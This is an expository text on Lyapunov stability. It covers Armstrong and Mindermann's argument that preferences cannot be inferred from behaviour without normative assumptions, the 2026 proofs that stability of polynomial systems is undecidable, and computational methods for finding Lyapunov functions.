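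It is less certain that simplicity favours the degenerate explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is considerably more complex, because it must specify the exact size of every human bias. They also point out that judgements of rationality differ between cultures and even within one person over time, which supports the conjecture but does not prove it. If the shortest program for a person's policy works by representing a reward and planning for it, the reasonable explanation may be about as short as the degenerate ones, though simplicity would still not single it out.

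Armstrong and Mindermann also explain why several proposed repairs fail. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the planner that ignores the reward, because that planner takes hardly any longer to run than the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate explanation makes one of the two trivial. Requiring both to be similarly complex excludes the three examples, but using the first explanation in some states and the second in others can spread the complexity between planner and reward. A more basic objection is that program length depends on the programming language, and some language makes the right explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but choosing such a language would require already knowing the right explanation.

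Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as a plausible reward or as approximately rational behaviour. People's judgements of one another's preferences often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions. The assumptions need not be detailed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a method that starts with a planner that is rational apart from random errors and then adapts it to fit an agent with systematic biases.

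We could also look at how the agent computes its actions. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to match his bet. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win, and here these goals give her exactly opposite rewards. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet if the chance is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and matches the bet if the chance is below one half. Both programs match the bet, but they suggest opposite preferences. This inference works only if the variable that looks like an estimate of her chance of winning really is one, which also needs evidence.

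## Whether an algorithm can decide stability (1976–2026)

The converse theorems guarantee a Lyapunov function for every asymptotically stable equilibrium, but they provide no way to tell from the equations which equilibria are asymptotically stable. One can put three different questions to an algorithm:

- Is this equilibrium stable?
- Does it have a Lyapunov function in a given class, such as the polynomials of degree 4?
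- If someone guarantees that it is asymptotically stable, what is a Lyapunov function for it?

For a linear system, solving the equation AᵀP + PA = −I answers all three questions. For polynomial systems, they need separate answers. An algorithm can decide the second question for each fixed degree. The question is whether some choice of coefficients makes V positive and its orbital derivative negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. This is a statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, inequalities and quantifiers, and Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every such statement, though often very slowly. The first question stayed open for fifty years, until two preprints in autumn 2026 gave proofs that no algorithm can decide it.

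### Arnold's problem

In a 1976 list of open problems, Vladimir Arnold asked whether an algorithm can decide if an equilibrium of a polynomial system is stable. He fixed the number of variables and the degree and required rational coefficients, so the input is a finite list of whole numbers.

The linear part of the system at an equilibrium often determines whether the equilibrium is stable. If all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, and if any has a positive real part, it is unstable. The difficult case is when no real part is positive but some are zero. For instance, x′ = −x³ and x′ = x³ both have zero linear part at the origin, but the origin is stable only for the first.

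Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, quote a later and fuller statement by Arnold. He hoped an algorithm existed for degree 1 and said one existed for a single variable. He conjectured that no algorithm exists when the degree and the number of variables are large enough, and suggested that three variables and degree 3, or even degree 2, might suffice. He was less certain about two variables.

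Partial answers came from non-polynomial systems. In 1993, da Costa and Doria proved that stability is undecidable if the equations may contain functions such as sines and exponentials, meaning that no algorithm always gives the right answer for such systems. Sines can be used to test whether a number is whole, because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is whole. A nonzero polynomial in one variable can't provide this test because it has only finitely many zeros.

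Blondel, Bournez and colleagues proved in 2001 that global asymptotic stability is undecidable for some discrete-time systems, including those that multiply the state by a matrix and then cut off each coordinate at fixed limits. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, explain that such results did not settle Arnold's problem because earlier proofs either used rules with corners, which are not polynomial, or concerned a single trajectory, whereas stability depends on every trajectory.

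### Hardness for cubic systems

*On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (Ahmadi, 2011) showed that the problem is at least very hard. A system x′ = f(x) is homogeneous of degree d if every term of f has degree d, so f(λx) = λᵈf(x). Doubling a state then multiplies its velocity by 2ᵈ, and trajectories have the same shape at every scale. Local and global asymptotic stability are therefore equivalent for these systems.

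Homogeneous systems of even degree are never asymptotically stable. If the degree d is even, then f(−x) = f(x), so reflecting a trajectory through the origin and running it backwards gives another trajectory. Every trajectory that approaches the origin therefore has a mirror image that leaves it. Degree one is the linear case, so the first difficult degree is three.

Ahmadi proved that deciding asymptotic stability for homogeneous cubic systems is strongly NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would give one for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. "Strongly" means that the problem remains NP-hard even if all the coefficients are small.

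The proof starts from a logic puzzle that is already known to be NP-hard. Each variable is true (1) or false (0), and the puzzle lists triples of variables or their negations. The aim is to make exactly one item in each triple true. For a puzzle with the single triple x₁, x₂, x₃, define

V(x, y) = x₁²(y − x₁)² + x₂²(y − x₂)² + x₃²(y − x₃)² + y²(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − y)².

At y = 1, the first three terms are all zero only if every variable is 0 or 1, and the last is zero only if exactly one variable is 1. Each additional triple adds another squared term. At y = 0, V is x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + x₃⁴. So V is never negative, and it is zero away from the origin exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

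Following the steepest descent of V gives a homogeneous cubic system. If the puzzle has no solution, V is positive away from the origin and is a strict Lyapunov function. If it has a solution, V has a minimum there, so the solution is an equilibrium. In the example, (1, 0, 0) with y = 1 is a solution, and every multiple of this state is also an equilibrium. These equilibria come arbitrarily close to the origin, so the origin does not attract all nearby states.

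Here the system is a gradient system, and its objective V can be written down directly from the puzzle. The hard part is deciding whether the origin is the only minimum of V. Ahmadi and Parrilo adapted the proof to related problems, including whether a cubic system has a quadratic Lyapunov function near its equilibrium. So the second of the three questions can be NP-hard even for the simplest class of functions.

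### Stable systems without a polynomial Lyapunov function

Several examples show that one plan for deciding the stability of polynomial systems fails. The plan assumes that every asymptotically stable polynomial system has a polynomial Lyapunov function whose degree can be bounded in advance from the coefficients. Running Tarski's algorithm for each degree up to that bound would then decide stability.

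Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo (2011), in *A globally asymptotically stable polynomial vector field with no polynomial Lyapunov function*, found a very simple one:

x′ = −x + xy,  y′ = −y.

The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² proves that the origin attracts every state. Its orbital derivative is

−(x² + 2y² + x²y² + x²(1 − y)²) / (1 + x²),

which is negative everywhere except at the origin, and V grows without bound far away.

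No polynomial can do the same, because x can grow exponentially before it shrinks. While y is above 1, x moves away from zero. A trajectory that starts at (1, k), with k > 1, has y = ke^(−t), so y falls to 1 at time ln k. By then x has risen to e^(k−1)/k. For k = 10, the system goes from (1, 10) to about (810, 1), and for k = 20, from (1, 20) to about (8,900,000, 1).

A Lyapunov function V must therefore be lower at (e^(k−1)/k, 1) than at (1, k). If V is a polynomial, V(1, k) grows no faster than some power of k. But V(x, 1) is a polynomial in x that tends to infinity, so it grows at least in proportion to x, and its value at x = e^(k−1)/k grows exponentially in k. For large enough k, V would rise along the trajectory. The logarithm avoids this by turning exponential growth in x into linear growth. For k = 10, ln(1 + x²) + y² falls from 100.7 to 14.4.

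This obstacle exists only far from the origin. Where y < 1, the squared distance x² + y² falls along every trajectory, so the system has a polynomial Lyapunov function near its equilibrium. Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients*, give an example that has none even there. It is built from the function

W(x, y) = (x⁴ + y⁴) / (x² + y²), with W(0, 0) = 0.

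Let a and b be the two components of the gradient of W, each multiplied by (x² + y²)² to clear the denominator. The system is

x′ = −b − (x² + y²)a,  y′ = a − (x² + y²)b.

The terms −b and a move the state along the contours of W, and the other terms move it downhill. W therefore decreases everywhere except at the origin, and the origin attracts every state. But close to the origin, the downhill motion is much slower than the motion along the contours, because the downhill terms have degree 7 instead of 5.

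Suppose that a polynomial p were a Lyapunov function near the origin, and let q be the sum of its terms of lowest degree, k. To leading order, only the motion along the contours affects q, so q cannot rise along it. This motion goes all the way round each contour and returns to its start, so q must be constant on each contour of W. A homogeneous function with this property is a multiple of a power of W, which gives

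(x² + y²)ᵏ q² = c²(x⁴ + y⁴)ᵏ

for some nonzero c. If two polynomials are equal for all real numbers, they are also equal for complex ones. But for x = √−1 and y = 1, the left side is zero and the right side is not. The same argument excludes every function that has a convergent power series.

When a polynomial Lyapunov function exists, slow descent combined with fast rotation also makes its degree unpredictable. In one of Ahmadi's cubic examples in the plane, trajectories move almost exactly along the contours of x⁴ + y⁴, with a slight inward drift. The function x⁴ + y⁴ is a Lyapunov function for this system, but if the drift is weak enough, no homogeneous polynomial of degree 6 is one. In another family of cubic systems in the plane, the lowest degree of a polynomial Lyapunov function can be arbitrarily high.

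### A search that finds every stable homogeneous system

W is a ratio of two polynomials, and such functions are enough for every asymptotically stable homogeneous system. Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields*, proved this for continuously differentiable right-hand sides. If the right-hand side is polynomial, semidefinite programming, a standard kind of optimization, can always find the function. One can take it to have the form

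V(x) = p(x) / |x|^(2r),

where p is a homogeneous polynomial of degree 2r + 2. The function W has this form with r = 1.

For each r, Tarski's algorithm decides whether a suitable p exists, so one can try r = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stop at the first success. As Shevchenko and colleagues point out, this search stops if and only if the system is asymptotically stable. It answers the third question for homogeneous systems, because the search must end if the system is guaranteed to be stable. Without that guarantee, it answers only half of the first question, because there is no way to tell from a long search whether it will ever succeed.

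### Korda's proof for Lyapunov stability

*Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Korda, 18 September 2026) proves Arnold's conjecture for stability in Lyapunov's sense, which requires trajectories to stay near the equilibrium but not to converge to it. The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program and input. Korda turns the halting problem into a question about stability using a register machine, which stores a few whole numbers and can only add 1 to one of them, subtract 1, or test for zero. For any input n to this machine, Korda shows how to compute a homogeneous polynomial system whose origin is stable exactly when the machine halts on n. An algorithm that decides stability would therefore solve the halting problem.

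Homogeneity makes the construction possible. Trajectories look the same at every scale, so the origin is stable exactly when, for some constant C, no trajectory ever gets more than C times as far from the origin as it started. Homogeneity also lets us separate the direction of the state from its distance r to the origin. After time is rescaled, the direction evolves independently of r, and the logarithm of r changes at a rate that depends only on the direction.

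Korda reverses this separation. He starts with any polynomial system that has a polynomial output b(x), such as x′ = −x with output x². He adds one variable and builds a homogeneous system whose direction follows the original system, while ln r adds up the output. The new origin is stable exactly when the total output has one upper bound for all starting states and all times. In the example, the total output from x₀ is x₀²/2, which is finite for each x₀ but has no common bound. The new origin is therefore unstable, although no single trajectory grows without bound.

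The remaining step is to find a system whose total output is bounded exactly when the machine halts. This is difficult because stability concerns every starting state, including states that do not represent any stage of the computation. If the system simulates the machine and produces output at each step, then from some of these states it may run for an arbitrarily long time before anything useful happens.

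Korda solves this by restarting the machine with a growing budget of steps. When the budget runs out, the system erases everything except the budget, loads the input n, raises the budget by at least 1 and starts again. It produces output only at restarts. If the machine halts on n after T steps, then from any starting state there are at most T restarts before the budget is large enough to finish, so the total output is bounded. If the machine never halts, the restarts never end and the total output is infinite. T appears only in the proof, not in the equations.

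The solution of a differential equation changes continuously, so it can only approximate the machine's steps. Korda's system keeps two copies of the machine's state, and a rotating clock makes each copy move towards its target while the other stands still. This motion follows a cubic equation like x′ = −x³, whose solution is within 1/√(2t) of zero at time t wherever it started. With x′ = −x, the remaining error would be proportional to the initial one, which could be arbitrarily large. The copying also speeds up over time, so the errors add up to a small total even over infinitely many steps. Extra variables allow polynomials to replace the absolute values in this design.

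### The proof for global asymptotic stability

Korda's main theorem does not cover convergence. Shevchenko and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether a homogeneous system is globally asymptotically stable, for every odd degree from 3 upwards and every sufficiently high dimension. Even degrees are trivial and degree one is decidable, so the question is now settled for every degree in high dimensions.

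Convergence depends less on the total growth of ln r than on its long-run average rate. The distance to the origin may rise for a while, as long as the average rate is negative for every distribution over directions that is unchanged by the motion. Shevchenko and colleagues therefore needed a system in which the sign of a long-run average depends on whether a program halts.

They start from the solution of Hilbert's tenth problem, completed by Yuri Matiyasevich in 1970, which converts the halting of a program into the existence of a whole-number solution to a polynomial equation. A simple equation shows how an average can detect a solution. To find out whether n² = c has one, choose positive weights wₙ with a finite sum and consider

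Σ wₙ e^(i(n² − c)t), summing over all whole numbers n.

Each term with n² ≠ c goes round a circle in the complex plane and averages to zero over a long time. A term with n² = c is constant and contributes wₙ. The average is therefore w₃ + w₋₃ for c = 9, and zero for c = 10. The actual proof handles several equations at once, using angles whose speeds are square roots of different primes so that failures in different equations cannot cancel and make a term constant.

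Sums of this kind satisfy polynomial differential equations, so a polynomial system can compute them as it runs. Most starting states do not lead to the intended computation, so further terms detect these trajectories and keep them from affecting the answer. The last step makes the system homogeneous. The origin of the resulting system is globally asymptotically stable exactly when the program halts.

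This first construction has a high degree, which Shevchenko and colleagues reduce to three by using products of the old variables as new ones. For a system of degree 5 in x₁ and x₂, the new variables are x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². The rate of change of x₁² is 2x₁x₁′, which has degree 6 in the old variables and can be written with degree 3 in the new ones. The new variables can also take values that do not come from any x₁ and x₂, so an extra cubic term drives such states towards values that do, or towards the origin. The method also works for Lyapunov stability, and combining it with Korda's result shows that Lyapunov stability is undecidable for cubic systems in high dimensions.

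### What a search can and cannot confirm

The search through rational Lyapunov functions eventually confirms the stability of every asymptotically stable homogeneous system. Undecidability then implies that no search can confirm every failure of stability, since running such a search alongside the first would decide stability. Particular failures may still be easy to confirm, for example by finding a second equilibrium.

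Undecidability also limits how simple the Lyapunov functions can be. If one could compute an upper bound on r from the coefficients, the search could stop there and report that the system is not asymptotically stable. That would decide stability, so no such bound is computable. Therefore, for any computable formula, some stable cubic system has a Lyapunov function whose polynomials must be of higher degree than the formula predicts. The search finds a Lyapunov function for every stable cubic system, but there is no way to compute in advance how long it will take.

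Lyapunov stability is harder to decide. In Korda's main construction, halting makes the origin stable, so no search can confirm every case of instability. A supplement to his paper gives a five-dimensional construction in which halting makes the origin unstable, so no search can confirm every case of stability either. Shevchenko and colleagues draw the second conclusion only under an extra assumption about the machine in the supplement, but it is enough that the machine's halting problem is undecidable. A search that confirmed every stable case would confirm every case in which the machine runs forever, which would make the halting problem decidable. The converse theorems show a similar difference between the two kinds of stability, since stability alone does not guarantee a Lyapunov function that depends only on the state.

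For systems that are not homogeneous, it is still unknown whether a search can confirm every case of asymptotic stability. Every asymptotically stable system of this kind has a smooth Lyapunov function, but nobody knows a class of functions large enough to include one for each system and simple enough to search.

### Open cases and the state of the proofs

| Property | Systems | Status |
|---|---|---|
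| Local exponential stability | all polynomial systems | decidable in polynomial time |
| Both kinds of stability | linear, or homogeneous with at most two variables | decidable |
| Global asymptotic stability | homogeneous, odd degree from 3, high dimension | undecidable |
| Lyapunov stability | homogeneous, odd degree from 3, high dimension | undecidable |
| Lyapunov stability | homogeneous, five variables, some high degree | undecidable |
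| Local or global asymptotic stability | general, any degree from 3, high dimension | undecidable |
| Both kinds of stability | homogeneous, degree 3, three variables | open |
| Lyapunov stability | homogeneous, degree 2 | open |
| Both kinds of stability | general, two variables | open |

"High dimension" means at least N dimensions. Shevchenko and colleagues prove that such an N exists and say that it is very large, but do not calculate it. Arnold's guess of three variables and degree 3 is therefore still undecided.

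Both papers are preprints, and both rely heavily on AI. Korda states that he obtained his results using ChatGPT 6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and "takes no intellectual credit". Shevchenko and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra generated and formalized their original results on 26 July 2026, before Korda's preprint appeared. They then restructured the paper, checked the arguments themselves and take full responsibility for it.

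Both papers come with formal proofs in Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so the main theorems do not rest only on trust in these models. Korda's formalization covers his main theorem but not the claims in the supplement, which include the results for five and for two variables. Shevchenko and colleagues formalized their main theorem, the results for non-homogeneous systems, and the undecidability of Lyapunov stability for cubic systems. For the undecidability result, they formalized Korda's reduction again without using his code, which checks his argument separately. Lean cannot check whether a formal statement has its intended meaning, so Shevchenko and colleagues also compared the formal versions of their headline results with the written ones by hand.

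### What undecidability means for one system

An undecidability theorem rules out a single algorithm that correctly decides stability for every system in an infinite family. Any particular system is still either stable or not, and the proof may be short, as it was for x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y. The theorems are therefore no reason to abandon the analysis of a particular machine or model, or to doubt a Lyapunov function that someone has found and checked.

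Many of the hard cases are also borderline. A homogeneous system of degree 3 or more has no linear part, so adding −εx to its velocity makes the origin asymptotically stable for any ε > 0, however small, and adding εx makes it unstable. In applications where the linear part already gives exponential convergence near the equilibrium, local stability is easy to decide, but global stability can still be hard. According to Shevchenko and colleagues, Korda's supplement proves that global asymptotic stability is undecidable even for systems of the form x′ = F(x) − x, with F homogeneous of high degree. Their linear part is −x, so all nearby states converge exponentially, but no algorithm can decide whether the basin includes every state.

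If a set of axioms proves only true statements about homogeneous cubic systems, and a computer can check its proofs, then in high dimensions there are specific systems that are not globally asymptotically stable but cannot be proved so from the axioms. Otherwise, a computer could confirm every failure of stability by going through all possible proofs, and no search can do that. By contrast, every asymptotically stable homogeneous system has a finite proof of stability, which consists of checking a rational Lyapunov function.

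## Computing and learning Lyapunov functions (2000–2026)

According to the two 2026 preprints described in the previous section, no algorithm can decide stability for every polynomial system, but several methods find Lyapunov functions for many particular ones. The proofs of the converse theorems are little help, because their formulas require the trajectories. Giesl and Hafstein (2015), in *Review on Computational Methods for Lyapunov Functions*, quote Krasovskii's 1959 remark that the hope of getting a practical construction from these proofs had not been realized. The methods they survey instead restrict the search to a family of functions that a computer can handle, called the template, such as polynomials of degree 4. The main difficulty is then to show that a candidate decreases along trajectories at every one of the infinitely many states in a region.

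### Sums of squares

If the system and V are both polynomial, the two Lyapunov conditions require the polynomials V and −V′ to be positive away from the equilibrium. Even checking that a given polynomial of degree 4 is never negative is NP-hard. In his 2000 doctoral thesis, Parrilo therefore replaced positivity with the requirement that the polynomial be a sum of squares of other polynomials, which is a stronger condition but easier to check.

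To test this, one writes the polynomial as zᵀQz, where z is a list of products of the variables and Q is a symmetric matrix. If Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀQz is never negative for any z, then factorizing Q gives the squares. Q is usually not unique. In one of Parrilo's examples,

F = 2x₁⁴ + 2x₁³x₂ − x₁²x₂² + 5x₂⁴

with z = (x₁², x₂², x₁x₂), every matrix of the form

[[2, −λ, 1], [−λ, 5, 0], [1, 0, 2λ − 1]]

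gives the same F, because x₁² times x₂² equals the square of x₁x₂. For λ = 0 the matrix has a negative entry on its diagonal, so it proves nothing. For λ = 3 it is positive semidefinite and gives

F = ½(2x₁² − 3x₂² + x₁x₂)² + ½(x₂² + 3x₁x₂)².

Semidefinite programming searches for such a λ efficiently. It can search for V at the same time, because V and −V′ are both linear in the coefficients of V.

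Take another system from Parrilo's thesis:

x₁′ = −x₁ − 2x₂²,  x₂′ = −x₂ − x₁x₂ − 2x₂³.

With the template V = ax₁² + bx₂² and z = (x₁, x₂, x₂²), −V′ has the matrix

[[2a, 0, 2a + b], [0, 2b, 0], [2a + b, 0, 4b]].

For positive a and b, this is positive semidefinite exactly when 2a · 4b ≥ (2a + b)², which simplifies to (2a − b)² ≤ 0. So b must equal 2a. Setting a = 1 gives V = x₁² + 2x₂² and

−V′ = 4x₂² + 2(x₁ + 2x₂²)²,

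which is positive everywhere except at the origin. The origin therefore attracts every state. The squared distance x₁² + x₂² would not have shown this, since it rises at a rate of 22.5 at the state (−13.5, 3).

The example also shows why rounding matters. If a solver returned b = 2.01 instead of 2, V would still fall wherever |x₂| is below about 283, but not everywhere. Because a small numerical error can turn a global proof into a local one, one has to check the returned function exactly. Larger templates usually leave more room for such errors. Ahmadi and Parrilo note that interior-point solvers, the usual kind, generically return strictly positive functions, although the sum-of-squares conditions require only nonnegative ones.

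For local stability, it is enough that V falls in a region around the equilibrium, and a multiplier can express this restriction. To show that −V′ ≥ 0 wherever g ≥ 0, one looks for a sum of squares s such that −V′ − s·g is also a sum of squares. For x′ = −x + x³ and V = x², −V′ = 2x²(1 − x²). Choosing g = 1 − x² and s = 2x² makes −V′ − s·g zero, which proves that V falls throughout the basin from −1 to 1.

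The free toolbox described in *SOSTOOLS Version 4.00 Sum of Squares Optimization Toolbox for MATLAB* (2013) converts problems like these into semidefinite programs.

### Where sums of squares fall short

Some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. Hilbert proved that such polynomials exist, and Theodore Motzkin later found a simple one:

x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y².

The polynomial is nonnegative because the average of its first three terms is at least the cube root of their product, which is x²y². Parrilo shows that adding a constant, however large, never makes it a sum of squares. Multiplying it by x² + y² + 1 gives a sum of squares, which proves that the original polynomial is nonnegative because the factor is positive. The product has a higher degree and requires a larger matrix.

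Ahmadi and Parrilo give an example in which this gap makes a sum-of-squares search fail, even though the system has a polynomial Lyapunov function of the degree searched. They also prove that if a homogeneous system has any polynomial Lyapunov function, a search at some higher degree succeeds. The same holds for systems with two variables under a mild extra assumption. But some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function, as the previous section showed. A failed search therefore shows only that the template contains no function of the required kind, not whether the system is stable.

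### Triangles and kernels

One method that does not need polynomials divides the region into triangles, or their higher-dimensional counterparts, and takes V to be linear on each. The unknowns are the values of V at the corners. The gradient of V is constant on each triangle and depends linearly on these values, so linear programming can find values that make V fall at every corner.

Checking the corners of each triangle is enough if the test includes a margin for error. Inside a triangle, the velocity differs from the weighted average of the corner velocities by at most E, which for smooth equations shrinks with the square of the triangle's size. If V falls at each corner at a rate greater than E times the length of V's gradient, it falls throughout the triangle. The earlier method of Björnsson and colleagues used the same kind of function, but computed the corner values by simulation and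 then tested them.

Kernel methods fix the rate of descent instead. One chooses a positive function p and looks for a V that satisfies

∇V(x)·f(x) = −p(x)

at a finite set of points. V is a weighted combination of smooth bumps centred on or near those points, and solving a system of linear equations gives the weights. Between the points the equation holds only approximately, with an error that shrinks as the points get closer together. Once the error is smaller than p, V must fall.

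This argument fails near the equilibrium, where p tends to zero and eventually drops below any fixed error. In *Approximation of Lyapunov Functions from Noisy Data*, Giesl, Hamzi and colleagues (2016) also consider a function that falls at a constant rate. This function diverges at the equilibrium, but one can construct it without knowing where the equilibrium is.

### Conley's decomposition as a graph

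The methods above start from an equilibrium that one hopes is stable. A graph can instead approximate Conley's whole decomposition, including cycles and chaos. To build it, we divide the space of states into boxes and draw an arrow from box G to box H if the system might go from somewhere in G to somewhere in H in one step. The graph can have extra arrows to allow for numerical errors, but it must include an arrow for every transition the system can make. Every real trajectory then follows a path in the graph, so if no path from a box leads back to it, no trajectory that leaves the box can return.

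Kalies, Mischaikow and VanderVorst developed the theory in 2005, and Ban and Kalies turned it into explicit algorithms in *A Computational Approach to Conley's Decomposition Theorem*. Their introductory example is the rule f(x) = 2.5x(1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 5/8, divided into five equal parts. The rule has an unstable equilibrium at 0 and a stable one at 0.6.

| Interval | Arrows to | Relative distance | Lyapunov function |
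|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | G₁, G₂, G₃ | 1 | 1 |
| G₂ | G₃, G₄ | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| G₃ | G₄, G₅ | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| G₄ | G₅ | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| G₅ | G₅ | 0 | 0 |

Only G₁ and G₅ lie on loops, and each contains one of the equilibria. G₅ is the attractor and G₁ its repeller. The third column gives each interval's relative distance, which is the distance from its midpoint to the attractor divided by the sum of the midpoint's distances to the attractor and the repeller. For intervals in neither set, the last column follows Ban and Kalies's rule. The value is half the largest relative distance along any path from the interval, plus half the largest value of the Lyapunov function among the intervals one step ahead. For G₃ this gives 0.25 + 0.04. Conley's proof also takes a maximum over the future and then a weighted average.

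Under suitable conditions on the grid and the arrows, the construction in the table converges to a continuous Lyapunov function as the boxes shrink. Numbering the intervals in downhill order would also give a function that falls along every arrow between different intervals, but such numberings ignore distance and in general do not converge to a continuous Lyapunov function.

Ban and Kalies applied the method to the van der Pol oscillator, a differential equation with an unstable equilibrium inside a stable cycle. They used 16,384 boxes and followed the flow for 0.2 units of time per step. The graph correctly had exactly two recurrent components, one for the equilibrium and one for the cycle.

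### Cost and dimension

Goullet, Harker and colleagues, in *Efficient Computation of Lyapunov Functions for Morse Decompositions*, made the graph method faster. Ban and Kalies had used every attractor in the graph, and s recurrent components can produce up to 2ˢ attractors. Goullet and colleagues proved that one attractor per component is enough. They also stopped comparing every box with every other to find distances, and used a shortest-path algorithm instead. For N boxes in d dimensions and E arrows, the time is at most proportional to

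s(dN + N log N + E).

They tested the method on a population model with two age groups. With 19.8 million boxes, it found five recurrent components, one of them a chaotic attractor in three pieces. Computing the Lyapunov function took 86 minutes and 3.7 gigabytes of memory. Storing the grid more compactly reduced the memory to 1.7 gigabytes but increased the time to almost five hours. A model with three variables also took a few hours on a laptop.

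The formula is nearly linear in N, but N grows exponentially with dimension. An even grid of 19.8 million boxes has about 4,400 along each side in two dimensions, 270 in three and only 16 in six. Using small boxes only near the recurrent states helps if those states occupy a small part of the space.

Sum-of-squares programs grow more slowly. The table gives the size of the matrix for −V′ when the system has degree 3 and V has degree 4, and the number of boxes in a grid with 100 boxes along each side.

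| Variables | Rows of the matrix | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 19 | 10⁶ |
| 6 | 83 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 285 | 10²⁰ |
| 20 | 1,770 | 10⁴⁰ |

For a fixed degree, the number of rows grows only as a power of the number of variables, but a matrix with 1,770 rows still has about 1.6 million independent entries. Parrilo already considered this growth unacceptable for general problems with many variables and suggested exploiting symmetry or other structure.

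### Neural networks and counterexamples

A neural network can represent functions with far more complicated shapes than a low-degree polynomial, without a grid. Training makes V positive and falling at a finite sample of states, but this does not guarantee anything about the states in between. The usual remedy is a loop:

1. A learner adjusts V until it satisfies the Lyapunov conditions at all the training states.
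2. A verifier searches the whole region for a state that violates them.
3. If it finds one, the state joins the training set and the learner starts again. If the verifier proves that there is none, the loop ends.

The loop works for any template. For the linear system x₁′ = −x₁ + 4x₂, x₂′ = −x₂ from the first section, the template V = x₁² + cx₂² has only one number to learn, c. V changes at the rate −2x₁² + 8x₁x₂ − 2cx₂².

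| Round | Proposed c | Violating state | Rate of change of V there | New condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 4 | c > 3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | (2, 1) | 1 | c > 4 |
| 3 | 4.5 | none | | |

In the third round, the rate equals −2(x₁ − 2x₂)² − x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the origin.

For a network, such an identity is rarely available. Many verifiers therefore compute bounds for a whole box of states at once, and split the box if the bounds are too loose. For example, let c = 4.5 and let both coordinates range from 0.9 to 1.1. Bounding each of the three terms separately gives an upper bound of 0.77 on the rate of change of V, which is too loose to show that V falls, although the true rate at the centre is −3. After the box is cut into four, the upper bounds are all negative, so V falls throughout. Halving every side gives four boxes in two dimensions but 1,024 in ten. A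 network can represent V without a grid, but in the worst case the verifier still needs one.

Chang, Roohi and Gao introduced an influential version of the loop in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019). The learner adjusts a control rule together with V, and the loss penalizes negative values of V, positive rates of change and a nonzero value at the equilibrium. The verifier, a solver for inequalities between real numbers, never misses a violation, but it works with a small tolerance and may report violations that are not real. Near the equilibrium, V and its rate of change are too close to zero to check with that tolerance, so the method leaves out a small ball around the equilibrium, much as the kernel method does. If the linear part of the system is stable, a quadratic Lyapunov function can cover the ball.

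A trajectory may leave the checked region while V is falling, so a successful check does not prove that the whole region lies in the basin. In the linear example, suppose the verifier had checked only the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The trajectory from the corner (1, 1) soon leaves the square, with x₁ rising above 1.8. Trajectories are certain to stay inside only if they start in a level set that fits within the square, such as V ≤ 1. A fair comparison between methods therefore uses the size of the largest certified level set rather than that of the region checked.

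### Training on Zubov's equation

Zubov's function W equals 1 exactly at the edge of the basin, so learning it could give a much larger certified region. Several neural methods train a network to satisfy Zubov's equation, ∇W(x)·f(x) = −a(|x|)(1 − W(x)), at sampled states. The loss is the average squared difference between the two sides.

This loss alone is not enough, because the constant function W = 1 makes both sides of the equation zero everywhere. Requiring W = 0 at the equilibrium excludes that function, but a network could still rise steeply to 1 just outside the equilibrium, where there may be no samples. To prevent this, one can simulate some trajectories, add up their future cost, and also train W to match the resulting values.

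A small average loss also does not guarantee that W falls at every state, so the trained network still needs a verifier. W only has to fall to be a Lyapunov function, even if it does not satisfy the equation exactly. Well inside the basin, the equation makes W fall at a definite rate, so a network with some error can still fall there. Near the edge, 1 − W tends to zero, and so does the error that can be tolerated. The certified region therefore usually stops short of the edge, even if the network fits the equation closely.

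### Learning from trajectories

All these methods use the equations. If only recorded trajectories are available, no verifier can check the states between them, and the guarantee becomes statistical. Suppose that someone chooses V from K candidates because it falls along all of n independently sampled trajectories. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that it fails on a new trajectory from the same source is then at most

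ln(K/δ) / n.

With a million candidates, 10,000 trajectories and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.18%. In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2020), Boffi and colleagues prove bounds on the same failure probability for templates with continuously adjustable parameters, which give infinitely many candidates.

A low failure probability does not guarantee stability, because the rare failures might include another equilibrium. Boffi and colleagues therefore also use smoothness to convert their bounds into statements about the whole region. If the rate of change of V varies by at most L per unit of distance, and V rises at rate m at some state, then V also rises at every state within a distance m/L. A serious violation therefore occupies a ball of states, and it cannot exist if that ball has a higher probability than the bound allows.

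This argument weakens quickly as the dimension grows. Suppose the starting states are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, and at most 0.18% of them are bad. In two dimensions, the bad states cannot contain a ball of radius larger than 0.024. In ten dimensions, the limit is 0.48, so a ball of bad states could stretch almost from one side of the cube to the other.

Giesl and Hamzi's group study a different kind of data, consisting of states and noisy measurements of the velocity there. The noise has mean zero and bounded variance. Their method first estimates f from the data and then applies the kernel method to the estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rate of change of the resulting V along the true system differs from the chosen rate by at most a constant times

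A + ‖w‖/(λ√δ) + λ^(r−3/2) h + λ^(r−1/2).

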